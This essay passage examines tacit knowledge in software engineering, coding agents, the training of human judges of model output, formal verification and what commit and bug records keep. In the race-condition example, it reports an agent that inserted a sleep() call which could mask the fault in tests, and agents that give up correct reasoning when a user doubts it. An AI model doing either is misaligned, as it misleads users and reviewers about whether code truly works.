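Other writers accept that the missing knowledge can be put into words, and explain why models don't have it. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (January 2026), Edward Yang, a software engineer who blogs as ezyang, begins with a user who asks for a command-line calculator. The user would be annoyed if the agent also built a test suite, crash reports and a system for collecting usage data. But if the calculator will be released publicly, leaving out the tests would be negligent. Senior engineers are expected to work out what a project needs from its context, even when nobody asks.

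They do this by gathering context. A senior engineer hired to lead a large project does not start coding at once, but reads documents, talks to people, sits in with the engineers who handle live failures and takes on small tasks. Edward Yang sees three ways to give a model the same background:

- Someone writes it all down in the prompt, and does so again for every project.
- The model receives general instructions for finding out what it needs, which may include talking to people.
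- The model keeps learning on the job, as a person does.

Even a model that learns on the job would be slow to gain some of this context, because it can't learn what happens when a feature reaches users until the feature has reached them. Edward Yang therefore warns against assuming that the length of tasks models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organization METR, will keep growing at the present rate. He expects a sudden change in the trend once tasks need more context than the harness can supply as the model works.

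*The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026) makes a similar case about running live systems. Training on code works because tests can check the result quickly and cheaply. When engineers move a busy database to new servers, judging the result may take hours and depends on speed, cost, lost data and how many users a mistake affects. The same plan can be right on a quiet day and disastrous during a partial outage. Nobody can try it a million times, because each try needs a real system with real traffic. Only the engineers on call are qualified to score the decisions instead, and they are expensive and don't know the whole state of the system either.

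Beckett adds that this work has no standard form of publication. An open-source project comes with a description, code and tests, all linked. Operations teams have configuration files, instructions for handling failures, dashboards and postmortems, which aren't linked in the same way. The teams also have reasons to keep these materials private. A postmortem can expose weaknesses in a company's systems, and the company's operating instructions would be useful to attackers.

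He illustrates undocumented knowledge with the 2017 failure of Amazon's storage service S3. An operator ran a standard command to remove a few servers, mistyped one input and removed many more. Those servers also supported two other parts of the service, which then needed a full restart. The restart took hours because nobody had restarted them at that scale for years. The operator did not know everything that depended on those servers that day, although the command and the instructions contained no errors.

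Beckett describes this gap as structural and says more data wouldn't simply fix it, which makes him sound close to Naur. But he attributes it to the state of a live system, which keeps changing and is scattered over dashboards, recent decisions and the running software. An engineer could have told the operator what the servers supported. In a companion post, *AI for Production Engineering* (Beckett, 2026), he reports that software now commonly joins incident calls and transcribes them, including remarks such as "last time this looked like this, it was the CDN" (the network that delivers copies of a site's content from servers near its users). He regards these transcripts as one of the richest bodies of training material the field has had. However, they don't record whether the engineers were right.

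### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic knowledge is what bodies can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people pick it up by living among its members.

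Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, says that relational knowledge is "tacit for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or they may not realize what a newcomer needs to hear, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". He also thinks that science could in principle spell out somatic knowledge. He makes an exception only for collective knowledge, and even there he claims just that nobody can foresee how to spell it out.

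*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) seems to describe a case where people don't think to mention what an agent needs to know. In the study, developers worked with an agent in repositories they knew. The agent was sometimes a poor collaborator because it lacked what they had learned from experience, and they found it hard to know when and how to tell it such things. Similarly, the shop's engineers could easily mention the accounts report, but they wouldn't think to until someone asked about two o'clock.

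Collins says the three kinds are easy to confuse because they feel the same to someone who lacks them. In each case, people learn by spending time with those who know. His first research was on physicists trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) recalls that builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser failed. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode. This kept one wire short, which turned out to be essential, though some of them had no idea why. The physicists later understood the reason and wrote it down, but anyone who had watched the early attempts might have concluded that the skill of building the laser couldn't be put into words.

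Under this division, Edward Yang and Beckett write mostly about relational knowledge. Naur's claim depends on something closer to collective knowledge, because he says that only a person who understands the wider world can decide which parts of it matter to a program. At the shop, for example, someone has to decide whether the accountants can wait until four for their figures so that customers don't have to wait at all, and no log contains the answer. The sudden thought of connection pools is closest to somatic knowledge, if what a trained brain does counts as something a body can do. Collins doesn't regard somatic knowledge as permanently out of reach.

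An experiment with coding agents shows how easily relational knowledge can be mistaken for a deeper kind. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent programming tasks in specialized projects, and it solved 19.1% of them. Supplying all the existing code that each solution relied on raised this only to about 23%. In one task, the agent wrote a function that ran without error but failed every test. The function should have registered a language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program looked for it. Without the entry, they silently used a default model. Jiang and colleagues say that such knowledge "exists only in developers' minds".

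They then had the agent practise by rewriting existing functions. They removed a function's body, let the agent write its own version, and ran both versions on the same inputs. Where the results differed, the agent revised its version and wrote a short note on the convention it had missed. During later tasks, the harness showed the agent these notes whenever it opened related code, and the agent's success rate rose to 32.1%. Two engineers rated a sample of 75 notes for truthfulness, with an average score of 4.28 out of 5.

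The agent had therefore put into words much of what Jiang and colleagues call tacit. A lot of it did not require practice. When the agent took its notes directly from the source code, it solved 27.5% of the tasks, achieving nearly two thirds of the full improvement. The benefit varied between models, from 1.5 percentage points to almost 27. Practice can only reveal conventions that change a function's output. Because the existing function serves as the answer key, the agent would not have found out that the accountants need their figures by three.

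### The hunch explained an hour later

Suppose a senior engineer at the shop reads a proposal to enlarge the connection pool, dislikes it at once and can't say why. An hour later the engineer works out the reason. The database allows 200 connections in total, and the nightly backup needs 30 of them. Anyone can now check this, add it to the project's notes or train a model on it. If most expert hunches end this way, they can be put into words, given time.

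Polanyi would answer that the engineer knew something was wrong before having an explanation, and that others can learn about one discovery from the explanation without learning how to make the next. That seems right, since a list of everything the engineer noticed last year would not teach a newcomer what to notice tomorrow. Polanyi also cites experiments in which people learned to expect an electric shock after certain nonsense syllables, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones. The engineer's explanation might likewise have little to do with what prompted the hunch. This matters less for debugging than for psychology, because whether the limit of 200 connections exists does not depend on how the engineer came to think of it.

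Collins's work on gravitational-wave physicists contains a better reply. He sent several of them a professionally written paper from the fringe of their field, and they chose not to follow it up. When he asked why, some said they had never heard of the journal or the author, as Collins and Thorne report. These reasons are easy to write down, but they are worth something only when they come from a person who has been in the field long enough to have heard of most people in it. Similarly, an engineer who says "I've never seen this error before" tells colleagues something useful only if the engineer has run the system for years.

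So the objection refutes the claim that nobody can put an expert's particular insights into words. It doesn't show that anyone can explain the ability to have such insights, but a model might acquire that ability without an explanation.

### Patterns nobody has stated

Machine learning has been getting around Polanyi's problem for some time. The economist David Autor, who gave the problem its popular name in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), noted that computer scientists were trying to overcome it with machines that learn from human examples and infer rules people apply without understanding them. Subbarao Kambhampati observed in *Communications of the ACM* (2021) that AI had moved from tasks people have explicit knowledge of to those they have only tacit knowledge of. For example, a program can learn to recognize faces from labelled photographs, although people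 can't explain how they recognize faces themselves.

Code can show knowledge that its author never states. When an experienced programmer fixes a bug in one place and not another, the change records that choice, even if the programmer never gives a reason. A model trained on millions of such changes may learn to make similar choices. Polanyi's point that people know more than they can tell therefore doesn't by itself show that language models can't learn this knowledge from public code.

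Earlier predictions failed at the same step. Lowney (2026) reports in *Rise of the Machine* that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed computers could never drive cars, because driving relies on human skills that nobody can spell out as instructions. Collins made the same prediction on different grounds. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may well have been right that nobody can spell out these skills, but the engineers found they could manage without a complete set of instructions.

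*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) goes much further, arguing that the valuable part of a language model is the part that readable rules can't capture. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed experts and turned their answers into if-then rules, but the resulting "expert systems" worked only in narrow areas. Cheng reasons that if readable rules could describe everything a language model does, those rules would amount to an expert system, and since expert systems are weaker than language models, the rules must miss what makes the model valuable. The proof doesn't work, because the weakness of the rules people managed to write doesn't show that all possible rules would be weak. The history is still useful evidence, because programs trained on examples of what people do turned out much better than programs built from what experts could say.

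Some evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used simple statistical tests on the internal states of coding agents to recover properties of the program an agent was editing and of versions it had not yet written. An agent evidently holds information about code that it has not put into words, though this may not be the information an expert would use.

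The word "tacit" can mislead here too. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, but she uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition, under which a rule is tacit if it guides a system's behaviour without being spelled out anywhere in the system. One of her examples is a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which anybody can put into words. So even if she is right, it doesn't follow that models can learn what Polanyi's doctor learns at the bedside.

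Defenders of Polanyi and Naur can still reply that models learn from records, and that much expert judgement is never recorded. A senior engineer who talks a colleague out of a bad design over lunch prevents a bug that will never appear in any repository. Collins and Thorne make this point about science, where expert groups form their judgements largely in conversations that language models have no access to, and the written literature comes later. As old relational knowledge gets written down, new discoveries keep adding more that hasn't been, so a model trained on text will always be somewhat behind.

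This is a serious limit, but conversation can by definition be put into words, and companies are beginning to record it. Collins and Thorne accept that models could in principle learn from speech, but they worry about who would control which speech the models were trained on. They add that people learn from conversation in a structured order, with general training before a specialty, and that transcripts lack this structure.

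### What each view predicts

If the missing knowledge is mostly unavailable, giving it to a model should help a great deal. If it mostly can't be put into words, the gap should remain even when the model has every document a person could give it.

| Situation | If the knowledge is mostly unavailable | If it is mostly inexpressible |
|---|---|---|
| An agent receives complete notes and private records | It finds most of the faults an insider would | It still overlooks what applies to the case |
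| A company trains a model on its own incidents | The model clearly beats one trained on public data | The model gains little |
| The whole team leaves but its documents remain | Newcomers or agents can maintain the program | Changes pass the tests but gradually ruin the design |
| Models improve unevenly | Private systems with slow feedback come last | Judgements about what matters come last, even where feedback is quick |

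Beckett expects companies that own operational data to pull ahead. He expects tools to succeed first on work that a machine can check, such as forecasting how much capacity a system needs. He also suggests "canary" releases as a partial substitute for a test. In these releases, engineers try a change on a small share of users and compare the results.

A small trial shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. *AI Can Find the Code. It Didn't Know How the System Worked* (April 2026) describes a programmer's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21 old bugs in Jenkins, a public program of about two million lines. The model fixed 12 when it had only the bug report, and 13 when it had a full description that named the files to change. When asked to stop users from deleting a job that was still running, it added a check to one command. The proper fix was in the delete function, where it would cover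 every way of deleting a job. The post recommends better documentation, as if the knowledge were merely unavailable. But the model had the code and the names of the right files, and failed in much the same way as Naur's second group, which had plenty of documentation. With 21 bugs and one attempt at each, the result is suggestive at most.

Studies of bug histories can show how much programmers record, and experiments that give a model past incidents can show how much the unpublished part helps. Neither will fully distinguish the two views, because a partial improvement is compatible with both. A sharper test could build on Jiang and colleagues' method, in which the model's parameters never changed during practice, so anything it carried over to later tasks had to pass through written notes. A second copy could practise on the same functions while training changed its parameters. If that copy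 then debugged much better than the one with the notes, the difference would roughly measure what the notes could not convey.

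## The dispute over who will judge model output

Any such experiment needs a judge, meaning a person who can tell whether a model's code or diagnosis is right, and why. Everyday work with coding agents needs one too. If an agent at the online shop proposes a larger connection pool, a newcomer may notice only that the alarms have stopped. An engineer who has dealt with such pools can act as a judge, and will ask what uses up the existing pool every night.

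Some engineers fear that the profession will run short of judges. Their argument goes like this:

1. Companies that use models to write and repair code need people who can judge the results.
2. People learn to judge mainly by finding and fixing faults themselves.
3. Models now do the work in which beginners used to find and fix faults.
4. So fewer people will learn to judge, and the supply of judges will shrink as the present ones retire.

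A shrinking supply is a problem only if the need described in premise 1 lasts. Few people can still set type by hand, but this isn't a problem because printers no longer need that skill.

Premise 2 rests largely on what experienced people remember of their own careers. In *Earning taste and judgment*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) credits almost all of his judgment to thousands of repetitions of routine code, bug fixes and small problems. Many programmers would say the same, but such memories can't show that other routes would have failed.

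The work in premise 3 has already moved far at Anthropic. *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026), which draws on a securities filing, reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If a day's code took ten minutes to read in 2024, it would take seven and a half hours at the new rate. Engineers now mostly direct and review. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

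Anthropic makes Claude and has strong reasons to use it heavily, so other companies' figures may be much lower. Anthropic's figures also count code, so they don't show how much judging the engineers still do or whether the beginners among them learn less from it.

### Bainbridge's operators

Long before coding agents existed, Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the machine and takes over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have become an inexperienced one. And the operator usually takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

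Diagnosis has the same problem. To resolve an unusual situation, an operator must know how the process behaves, and Bainbridge held that people gain this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. Those who learn it in a classroom without practice understand little and soon forget it. The supervisors of the first automated plants had once run such plants by hand. Bainbridge reported some concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators would not have.

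Bainbridge also doubted that skilled people could supervise a machine properly. A company installs an automatic controller because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator, who can't follow the decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable, has been given what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

Programmers have one advantage over plant operators, which is time. An operator may have minutes to act, while a programmer can usually leave a proposed repair until the next morning, run it again and read it slowly. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her remark about later generations of operators is also a worry that she did not support with measurements.

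Bainbridge also observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. Similarly, a reviewer keeps learning how a coding agent goes wrong if it makes a mistake every other day, but not if it makes two a year, so better models would make reviewers harder to train. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training would have to teach general strategies.

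### A pause that hides a fault

Two Microsoft executives, Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, make the best-known version of the argument for software in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*. The two argue that coding agents give senior engineers an "AI boost" but impose an "AI drag" on beginners, who can't yet steer an agent or check its work. Companies therefore have an incentive to hire seniors and automate the juniors' work.

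Their main example is a race condition, a fault in which two parts of a program run at the same time and the result depends on which acts first. Suppose one part of the shop's service saves an order while another reads it to print a receipt. Occasionally the second part reads before the order is saved, finds nothing and crashes. A programmer could add sleep(), which makes part of a program wait for a set time. A pause of a tenth of a second before the read would usually give the save time to finish, but on a busy night the save might take longer, and the crash would return. A proper repair makes the second part wait until the save has finished.

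In Russinovich and Hanselman's case, an agent added a sleep() call to code that was crashing because of a race condition. They say the pause did not even reduce the risk, but a beginner might have accepted it if the crash had stopped appearing in tests. When the user objected, the agent replied that its reasoning had been wrong. That would not help a beginner much, because an agent may also retract correct reasoning when a user doubts it. The user then had the agent insert sleeps to trigger the race reliably, which made it easier to debug. An engineer needs to understand the program's timing to see why a pause could help reproduce the race but not fix it.

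The example supports premise 1, at least for the agents Russinovich and Hanselman were using. They mention dozens of similar mistakes but don't say how often agents make them, and agents have improved quickly.

They propose that companies keep hiring beginners and accept lower output at first. Software organizations have commonly had about ten beginners to each technical lead, and the beginners learned from simple fixes. Under the proposal, three to five beginners would work with a senior engineer trained to teach on the job, called a preceptor after the term used in nursing. They would spend at least a year together in a real product team. The beginners would take part in prompting, debugging and reviewing while the preceptor explained judgments that senior engineers normally leave unspoken. The preceptor would also read the beginners' chats with the coding assistant to find misunderstandings,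 and the assistant would have a mode that asks learners questions before it writes any code.

This resembles how Collins's laser builders learned, by spending time with people who already knew how to build the lasers. But Russinovich and Hanselman report no trial of it and say little about why a company would pay for it.

### Who pays for the training

A. Jesse Jiryu Davis, an engineer who mentored dozens of beginners at the database company MongoDB, thinks companies mostly won't train junior programmers. Companies used to train juniors as a side effect of getting code written. If a junior left after two years, the company lost part of its investment, but the code had justified the expense. Once a model can write that code, the company is paying only for training, and it may lose the trainee to a competitor that has paid for none. Davis calls this a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone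 draws on a shared resource and nobody has enough reason to maintain it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a beginner takes two years to train and costs the company $160,000 a year in pay and senior engineers' time. For the next five years, the engineer is worth $80,000 a year more than their pay, or $400,000 in total, to whichever company employs them. Suppose also that half of all trainees leave as soon as they finish training.

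| | Before coding models | With coding models |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and seniors' time over two years | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Value of the trainee's work over two years | $260,000 | $20,000 |
| Net cost of training | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Expected gain afterwards (half of $400,000) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Result for the company | +$140,000 | −$100,000 |

The trainee's work loses value because a model can do the same work for very little money. Training still benefits the industry as a whole, which spends $300,000 and gains $400,000. But the company that provides the training breaks even only if three quarters of its trainees stay, and a competitor can hire the others without paying for their training.

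Davis suggests contracts that tie trainees to an employer for several years, or a levy on all employers that the government waives for those that train workers. Britain has a levy of this kind, at 0.5% of payroll. Davis expects the contracts to be economically harmful, because freedom to change jobs helped make Silicon Valley productive.

The commons argument applies best to general debugging methods and knowledge of technologies, which an engineer can take to any employer. It is weaker for system-specific knowledge, because the shop can't hire a competitor's engineer who already knows about its accounts report, so it has to train somebody.

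### Beginners who pay off sooner

Kent Beck, in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*, thinks companies draw the wrong conclusion from the cost of hiring juniors. At first, a new junior costs more than they produce, a period Beck calls the "valley of regret", and the company loses money on anyone who leaves during it. If 20% of juniors leave each year and the period lasts 24 months, 1 − 0.8² = 36% leave before it ends. Beck believes a junior who uses an AI assistant well can get through it in nine months, which cuts the share to 1 − 0.8^0.75 ≈ 15%.

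The shorter period also reverses the result in the invented example. At a net $150,000 a year, nine months of training costs $112,500, so the company gains $87,500 even if half of its trainees still leave. Beck in effect denies premise 3, since on his account beginners keep doing the work with a model's help and companies have a reason to let them.

The reply depends on how juniors spend the nine months. Beck describes a junior who spends twenty minutes comparing options the assistant found, instead of three hours working out which programming interface to use. The junior should use the saved time to ask how else the task could be done, whether the code could be simpler and what tests are missing. Beck insists on managing juniors "for learning, not production", and says this won't happen by itself. But a company that hires juniors because they become productive quickly will be tempted to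 fill the saved time with another feature to build. The nine months is also only an estimate of when a junior becomes profitable, based on watching people who use the tools well. A junior may reach that point without having seen enough failures to judge a model's repair.

Senior engineers at a February 2026 retreat in Utah took a similar view. *The future of software engineering* (2026), Thoughtworks's report on the retreat, describes juniors as more profitable than ever because AI tools get them through the early loss-making phase sooner. It also compares hiring them to buying a call option, a modest payment now for the chance of a larger gain later. The report gives no figures for this. Participants were more worried about mid-level engineers hired during the long boom, who may never have learned the fundamentals. One participant pointed out that code review had always been a way to learn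 as well as a check on quality.

The mood had changed by June, when a second retreat was held in Switzerland. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that people in at least six sessions feared an "apprenticeship crisis", in which juniors never get to struggle with real code and real failures. Some companies were already trying remedies, such as having a senior lead the design discussion while juniors prompt the agents, or setting exercises without AI. These remedies are similar to Bainbridge's hours of manual control. The views expressed at both retreats could be right, since a junior can earn a company money sooner and still learn less.

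### Proofs and reviewing models instead of people

Other writers deny premise 1 because they expect machines to do the judging. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, because a small checking program rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic and a company called Theorem did this on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs of security properties in 123 open-source libraries. The team started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any crash it. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a fuzz test tries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs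 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team proved that 239 test programs end normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a program called Rocq checked them. Claude also patched bugs found along the way, and the project took a few weeks.

If judging takes this form, it needs far fewer people. According to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq code for the project. Nobody has to read the proofs in that code. A judge would mainly have to examine the statements proved, which are all of one kind, and the description of the computer the programs are supposed to run on.

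Those statements don't require correct answers, so a library could pass and still give wrong ones, as long as it doesn't crash. The proofs also assume that each program has a single thread, meaning it does one thing at a time, so they could not have covered a race between two threads, the kind of fault in which a misplaced sleep() causes harm.

A proof may also be about the wrong thing, because it concerns a mathematical description of a program and that description can be inaccurate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that when researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, it more or less reproduced the appendix of the original paper on the method. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by working from the compiled programs, although they still relied on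 a model of the processor and of Linux. The software that a verified program depends on can fail too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the supporting code of Lean, the language used for a verified version of the compression library zlib.

Deciding what to prove is the hardest part to hand over to a model. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, describe a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language. The claim was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. An experienced reader who knew to look for this error might notice it in one line.

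People also make such mistakes. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents built on three different models to audit a collection of 161 programming tasks with formal statements of what each program should do. They found arguable errors in 80 of the statements, all of which the collection's creators had accepted. This counts against trusting proofs, because about half the statements may have been wrong. It also counts against trusting human judges, and suggests that models can do some of the judging better. But the audit also showed a problem with scoring one formal statement against another, since two different statements can both be defensible readings of the same task. Hillel Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". More proving can't settle which reading the user meant, so someone still has to decide.

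Models can also review ordinary code without a proof. One team at the June retreat combined automatic style and pattern checks with a "council of judges" made up of three models, and the share of changes accepted at the first attempt rose from about 60% to 80%. If people made the final decision, the council helped agents satisfy human judges but did not replace them. Thoughtworks also reports that nobody present could cite data on how many defects human reviewers catch. Without such data, it is hard to say how good a reviewing model would have to be.

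### If models overtake experts first

A critic could also accept that the supply of judges will shrink but deny that the need in premise 1 will last, because models will be better than any human judge before the shortage arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects models to surpass human experts soon. A programmer who is 35 today could work for another 30 years, so if models overtake experts well before then, today's judges will outlast the need for them. Davis thinks something like this is as likely as the shortage.

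But the shortage could begin well before anyone retires, if Bainbridge was right that people who only supervise lose their skill. And if a model outperformed every expert, its users would be like Bainbridge's operator, able to judge whether a result is acceptable to them but not whether the reasoning behind it is sound. That may be enough for a slow web page, since customers notice delays, but it is much less reassuring for a fault that nobody will notice until data has been lost.

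Companies have to decide about hiring before they know whether the forecast is right. In the invented example, Beck's shorter training period turned a loss of $100,000 into a gain of $87,500. If the company thinks there is an even chance that models will make its trainees' skills worthless as soon as they finish training, the expected gain before training costs falls from $200,000 to $100,000. This is less than the $112,500 that the training costs, so the company stops hiring beginners. If enough companies do the same and the forecast is wrong, they will have caused the shortage themselves.

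## How much of what failures teach is written down in public

If companies run short of people who can judge a model's work, later programmers and models will have only what those people wrote down. How much of that is public depends on what programmers record while fixing problems and on who owns the records.

No ordinary record contains everything that the engineers at the online shop learned from the two o'clock timeouts. A full account would list their suspicions in order, with the evidence that ruled each one out, and give the cause, the repair, and the repairs they rejected and why. It might also mention the engineer who once talked a colleague out of running a second report at the same hour, and so prevented a fault that nobody ever saw.

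| Record | What it usually keeps | What it usually drops |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The repair in its final form | The fault and the search for it |
| Commit (a saved change with a short message) | The lines before and after the change | Wrong suspicions, rejected repairs and often the reason |
| Bug report | Symptoms, some discussion, sometimes the cause | Conversations, and who worked out what |
| Question and answers | An error as it looked to someone who didn't understand it, and possible fixes | Most of the system, and whether the repair lasted |
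| Postmortem | The order of events, the cause and the lessons | Small failures, near misses and company secrets |
| Recorded session | Each step in order, including dead ends | Thoughts that nobody voiced |

### Commits without reasons

If the shop gives the accounts report its own database connections, the finished code looks like an ordinary design decision, and a later reader can't tell that it ended a month of timeouts. But a commit shows both the faulty lines and the repaired ones, and it has a message where the author can explain the change. In an old project whose author has left, that message may be the only explanation.

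In *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked how often commit messages explain both what changed and why. They sampled 1,649 messages from five popular Java projects and discarded 52 whose commits bundled several changes. Two researchers then independently labelled each remaining message. On average, 56% of a project's messages explained both. Another 28% lacked only the reason, 12% lacked only the description, and the rest had neither, such as the one-word message "Polish". The share with both ranged from about 42% to 82% across projects.

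Tian and colleagues marked the messages generously. A message passed if the reason for the change was obvious, as with a corrected spelling mistake, or if it linked to a bug report or pull request. They had also picked active projects where they expected to find good messages. They cite an earlier study of more than 23,000 open-source projects in which about 14% of messages were empty and 66% contained only a few words.

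Good commit messages can be very useful for debugging. Tian and colleagues read 252 of them and found that the most common way to give the reason for a change, used in 50 messages, was to describe where and how an error occurred. One programmer explained that unexpected character encodings could let "a misbehaving webserver" crash the program that contacted it.

Links are a weak substitute for an explanation in the commit message itself. *18 Million Links in Commit Messages* (2023) found that 34% to 43% of the links in its samples led to pages that no longer existed. In *Commit Message Matters*, Li and Ahmed (2023) found further problems with links to bug reports and pull requests, so they trained a classifier to read the linked pages along with the message. Using it, they found that message quality fell over time, although developers believed their own messages were getting better.

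Messages about security fixes on GitHub have also become worse. Islam and Zacchiroli (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, collected 50,673 security messages written between 1999 and October 2025, about half of them from GitHub. A program rated a message "good" or better only if it contained a security term, a word for the flaw and a word for the action taken. About 12% of GitHub messages up to August 2022 reached that level. Subtracting those from the full count leaves about 8% for the messages written since. On other hosts, including the Linux kernel's own, the share was 37%.

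Islam and Zacchiroli suggest that long-lived projects with formal rules for contributors encourage fuller messages. A template doesn't seem to have the same effect. Among messages that followed Conventional Commits, a popular template, 8% were good or better, compared with 24% of the others, though projects that use it may differ in other ways. Counting terms is a crude measure, since a message can contain the right terms without explaining anything.

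### Reasons scattered over several documents

A reason missing from the commit message may be recorded elsewhere. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) took 63 commits from Tian and colleagues' collection and gathered the associated bug reports, pull requests, review comments and code comments. Two people read 2,602 sentences from these documents and marked those that gave part of the reasoning behind a change.

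They found the goal of the change for 61 of the 63 commits, but the need for the change for only 34. For nine commits they found alternatives that the developers had considered, and for two they found evidence that the change worked.

One of their examples comes from OkHttp, a library that programs use to make web requests. A developer removed a feature in a commit with the message "Dropping ALPN support". (ALPN lets a program tell a server which protocols it can use.) The reason was in two bug reports. Part of an older version of Android could crash if several threads used the feature at once. One of the reports also listed workarounds that the developers had considered. A model trained on the commit alone would have no explanation for the removal, while a model that also had the reports could learn about the threading problem.

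Sun and colleagues worked from an existing list of 15 things that developers want to know about a change. The list includes rejected repairs but not suspected causes that turned out to be wrong. That omission makes sense in a study of changes, but wrong suspicions are a large part of debugging, and programmers learn from them what to check next time.

Scattered reasons can at least be recovered. Sun and colleagues built a tool called Argus, which uses a language model to search all the documents for a commit and summarize the reasoning. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it picked were relevant. No such tool can supply a reason that nobody wrote down. Sun and colleagues didn't include chats or mailing lists, so it is unclear from their study how many of the missing reasons were there.

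### Ten bugs at Microsoft

The way to find out what a record omits is to ask the people who were there. Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, did this for ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft, nine of them chosen at random and one that had come through customer support. They started from each bug's entry in the company's database, traced the people and documents involved, and interviewed 26 people. They also kept separate versions of each history to see how much they would have known at each stage. The totals for the ten bugs are:

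| Method | Events found |
|---|---|
| A program reads the bug's database entry | 103 |
| It also reads emails and other databases | 315 |
| A person reads all the electronic evidence | 519 |
| The researchers also interview those involved | 617 |

The database entry contained about a sixth of the events, while a person who read everything could find about five sixths. Much of what the entry lacked was in emails that no outsider could see. This supports the view that the missing knowledge is mostly unavailable to models rather than impossible to put into words. Language models can now do much of the reading that required a person in 2009, if a company gives them access.

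But some events matter more than others. The database entries were wrong or misleading for seven of the ten bugs. Without the interviews, the researchers would have missed important details of nine, even with all the electronic evidence. Interviews best explained why people had acted as they did, and Aranda and Venolia say these explanations often made sense of the whole history. In one case, a developer submitted hundreds of lines of new code soon after somebody found the bug. The developer had copied them from the code of a former employer, which Microsoft had since bought. In two other cases, somebody made the correct diagnosis early on, but colleagues ignored it among the many emails being sent. A model that learned from the final repair would not learn that somebody had made the correct diagnosis early on, or why colleagues had ignored it.

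Aranda and Venolia also surveyed Microsoft employees about the last bug each had helped to resolve, and 110 replied. The root cause was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 26% of the database entries, and the action taken to fix the bug was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 35%. For 23% of the bugs fixed by changing code, the entry had no link to the change.

Ten bugs at one company are a small sample, and only 7.3% of the people invited to take the survey answered. Aranda and Venolia thought that open-source projects might do better, because their members communicate mostly in writing. Sun and colleagues found no stated need for nearly half of the changes, which suggests that the problem exists there too. But they interviewed nobody about how the changes came about, so their study lacks the comparison that makes the Microsoft study valuable.

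### Questions, outages and recordings

On Stack Overflow, the best-known question-and-answer site for programmers, people often post an error message whose cause they don't know. They often list what they have tried, so the site also records some wrong suspicions. Other users propose causes, and readers vote on the answers. This makes the site a good source of knowledge about technologies. An engineer at the shop could have asked why requests time out while the database is half idle, and might have received an excellent answer about connection pools, but nobody on the site could have mentioned the accounts report.

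Public postmortems mostly cover large failures of running systems. A company usually writes one for its customers after it knows the cause, so it has little reason to describe the wrong guesses its engineers made along the way. Engineers rarely write publicly about a failure they notice and correct within five minutes, though it may teach them just as much.

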